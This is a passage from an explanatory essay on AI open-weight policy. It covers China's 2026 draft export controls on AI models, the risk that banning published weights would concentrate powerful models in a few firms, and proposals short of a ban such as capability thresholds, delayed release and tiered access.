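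On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Exporting models with at least 2 trillion weights, or with certain world-leading abilities, could require a licence, as Chan reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). The draft would ban exports of models trained on the most sensitive national data. One official aim is to prevent "improper proliferation", according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026).

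The draft nevertheless places few restrictions on publication. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an explainer from an account linked to state television, says that open-source releases would get a licence automatically, more or less on filing, and that DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and gone ahead with theirs. Technology already public would be exempt, which seems to cover Kimi K3 despite its 2.8 trillion weights. As in the American rule of 2025, a private transfer to one foreign company could face more scrutiny than a release to everyone. This makes sense if the aim is to manage trade and track exports, but the ruin argument implies the reverse.

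Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. Before the draft appeared, Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models were unlikely to stay freely downloadable. If he is right, the automatic licence may not last.

A joint rule would avoid some of these problems. Anthropic, which keeps its own models closed, opposes a ban on open weights but wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. It says the tests would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons out of self-interest. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in September the US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI.

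### Who would be left with the strongest models

A ban on publishing model weights would leave the strongest models with the companies that built them and the governments that regulate those companies. AI Frontiers calls this prospect "digital feudalism", in which hospitals, small firms and public agencies would rent essential tools from a few suppliers and could not inspect or adapt them. This outcome would conflict with part of the ruin argument itself, which is that exposure should be spread among many sources.

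Crop regulation gives some reason to expect that a precautionary rule would concentrate AI development in fewer companies. In a 2011 industry-funded survey, the consultancy Phillips McDougall put the average cost of bringing a new engineered trait to market at $136 million, about $35 million of it for regulation. Only large companies can easily pay that, though the research cost far more than the regulation. Training a leading AI model is also expensive, so a testing fee would exclude few developers of such models. A duty to prove every possible derivative safe would be harder to meet, and would fall only on developers who release their weights. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems and give other countries the lead in open models.

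Other countries have the most to lose from a ban. Anthropic's shutdown in June showed foreign customers that an American order could cut off their access overnight. Many now use Chinese open models, but CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* argues that Europe would only be replacing one dependency with another. The Chinese draft added to this worry. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) reads it as a sign that Beijing can cut off the supply of open models, even if it isn't doing so now. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* considers what the change could mean for countries that want control over their own AI.

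The two dependencies differ, though, because China could stop future releases but couldn't take back Qwen or Kimi K3 from people who already have the weights. That permanence protects foreign users, but it also makes open release a problem under the ruin argument. A rule that made models easier to recall would also make it easier for a foreign government to take them away.

### Proposals short of a ban

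Most proposals accept some risk and try to weaken one premise of the ruin argument at a time.

| Proposal | Premise it answers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Release could lead to ruin | Derivatives can cross the line later |
| Delayed release | Effects are unknown, and the model spreads before people learn from mistakes | Publication is still permanent |
| Tiered access | Nobody can recall the model | Testers may leak the weights |
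| Limits on hosts and computing power | Copies multiply without control | Small models and private copies |
| Barriers outside the model | Harm spreads through the system | Each barrier works for only some harms |

A capability threshold would confine strict rules to models that could help cause a harm that spreads. Anthropic and AI Frontiers disagree about much else, but both could accept independent testing before release, though AI Frontiers would consider requiring it only if necessary. Tests of ability set a better threshold than model size, because someone can distil a large model's skills into a much smaller one. But the tests would have to include fine-tuned versions and leave a generous margin for later improvements. The Wire China warns that if a regulator sets the threshold badly, an open model that passes can spread around the world.

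Delaying release gives defenders time to use a closed model before everyone has an open equivalent, but only if rivals wait too. If one developer withholds its weights for a year and another publishes an equally capable model after six months, the last six months of the delay protect almost nobody. AI Frontiers objects that an enforced delay would keep everyone who needs the best tools dependent on a few companies.

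Under the tiered access that Özcan and colleagues propose, some models might stay on their developers' servers indefinitely, with wider access for approved researchers. Developers could still recall these models as long as nobody leaks the weights, but somebody has to decide which researchers to approve. If governments decide by nationality, as the American order did in June, tiered access becomes another form of the dependency that foreign users want to escape.

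Of these measures, barriers outside the model come closest to what Taleb and colleagues recommend, and only they still work fully after the weights are public. For example, a DNA supplier can refuse a suspicious order whichever model the customer used. But the barrier has to exist before the model does, and it has to cover nearly every supplier, because a customer refused by one can try another.
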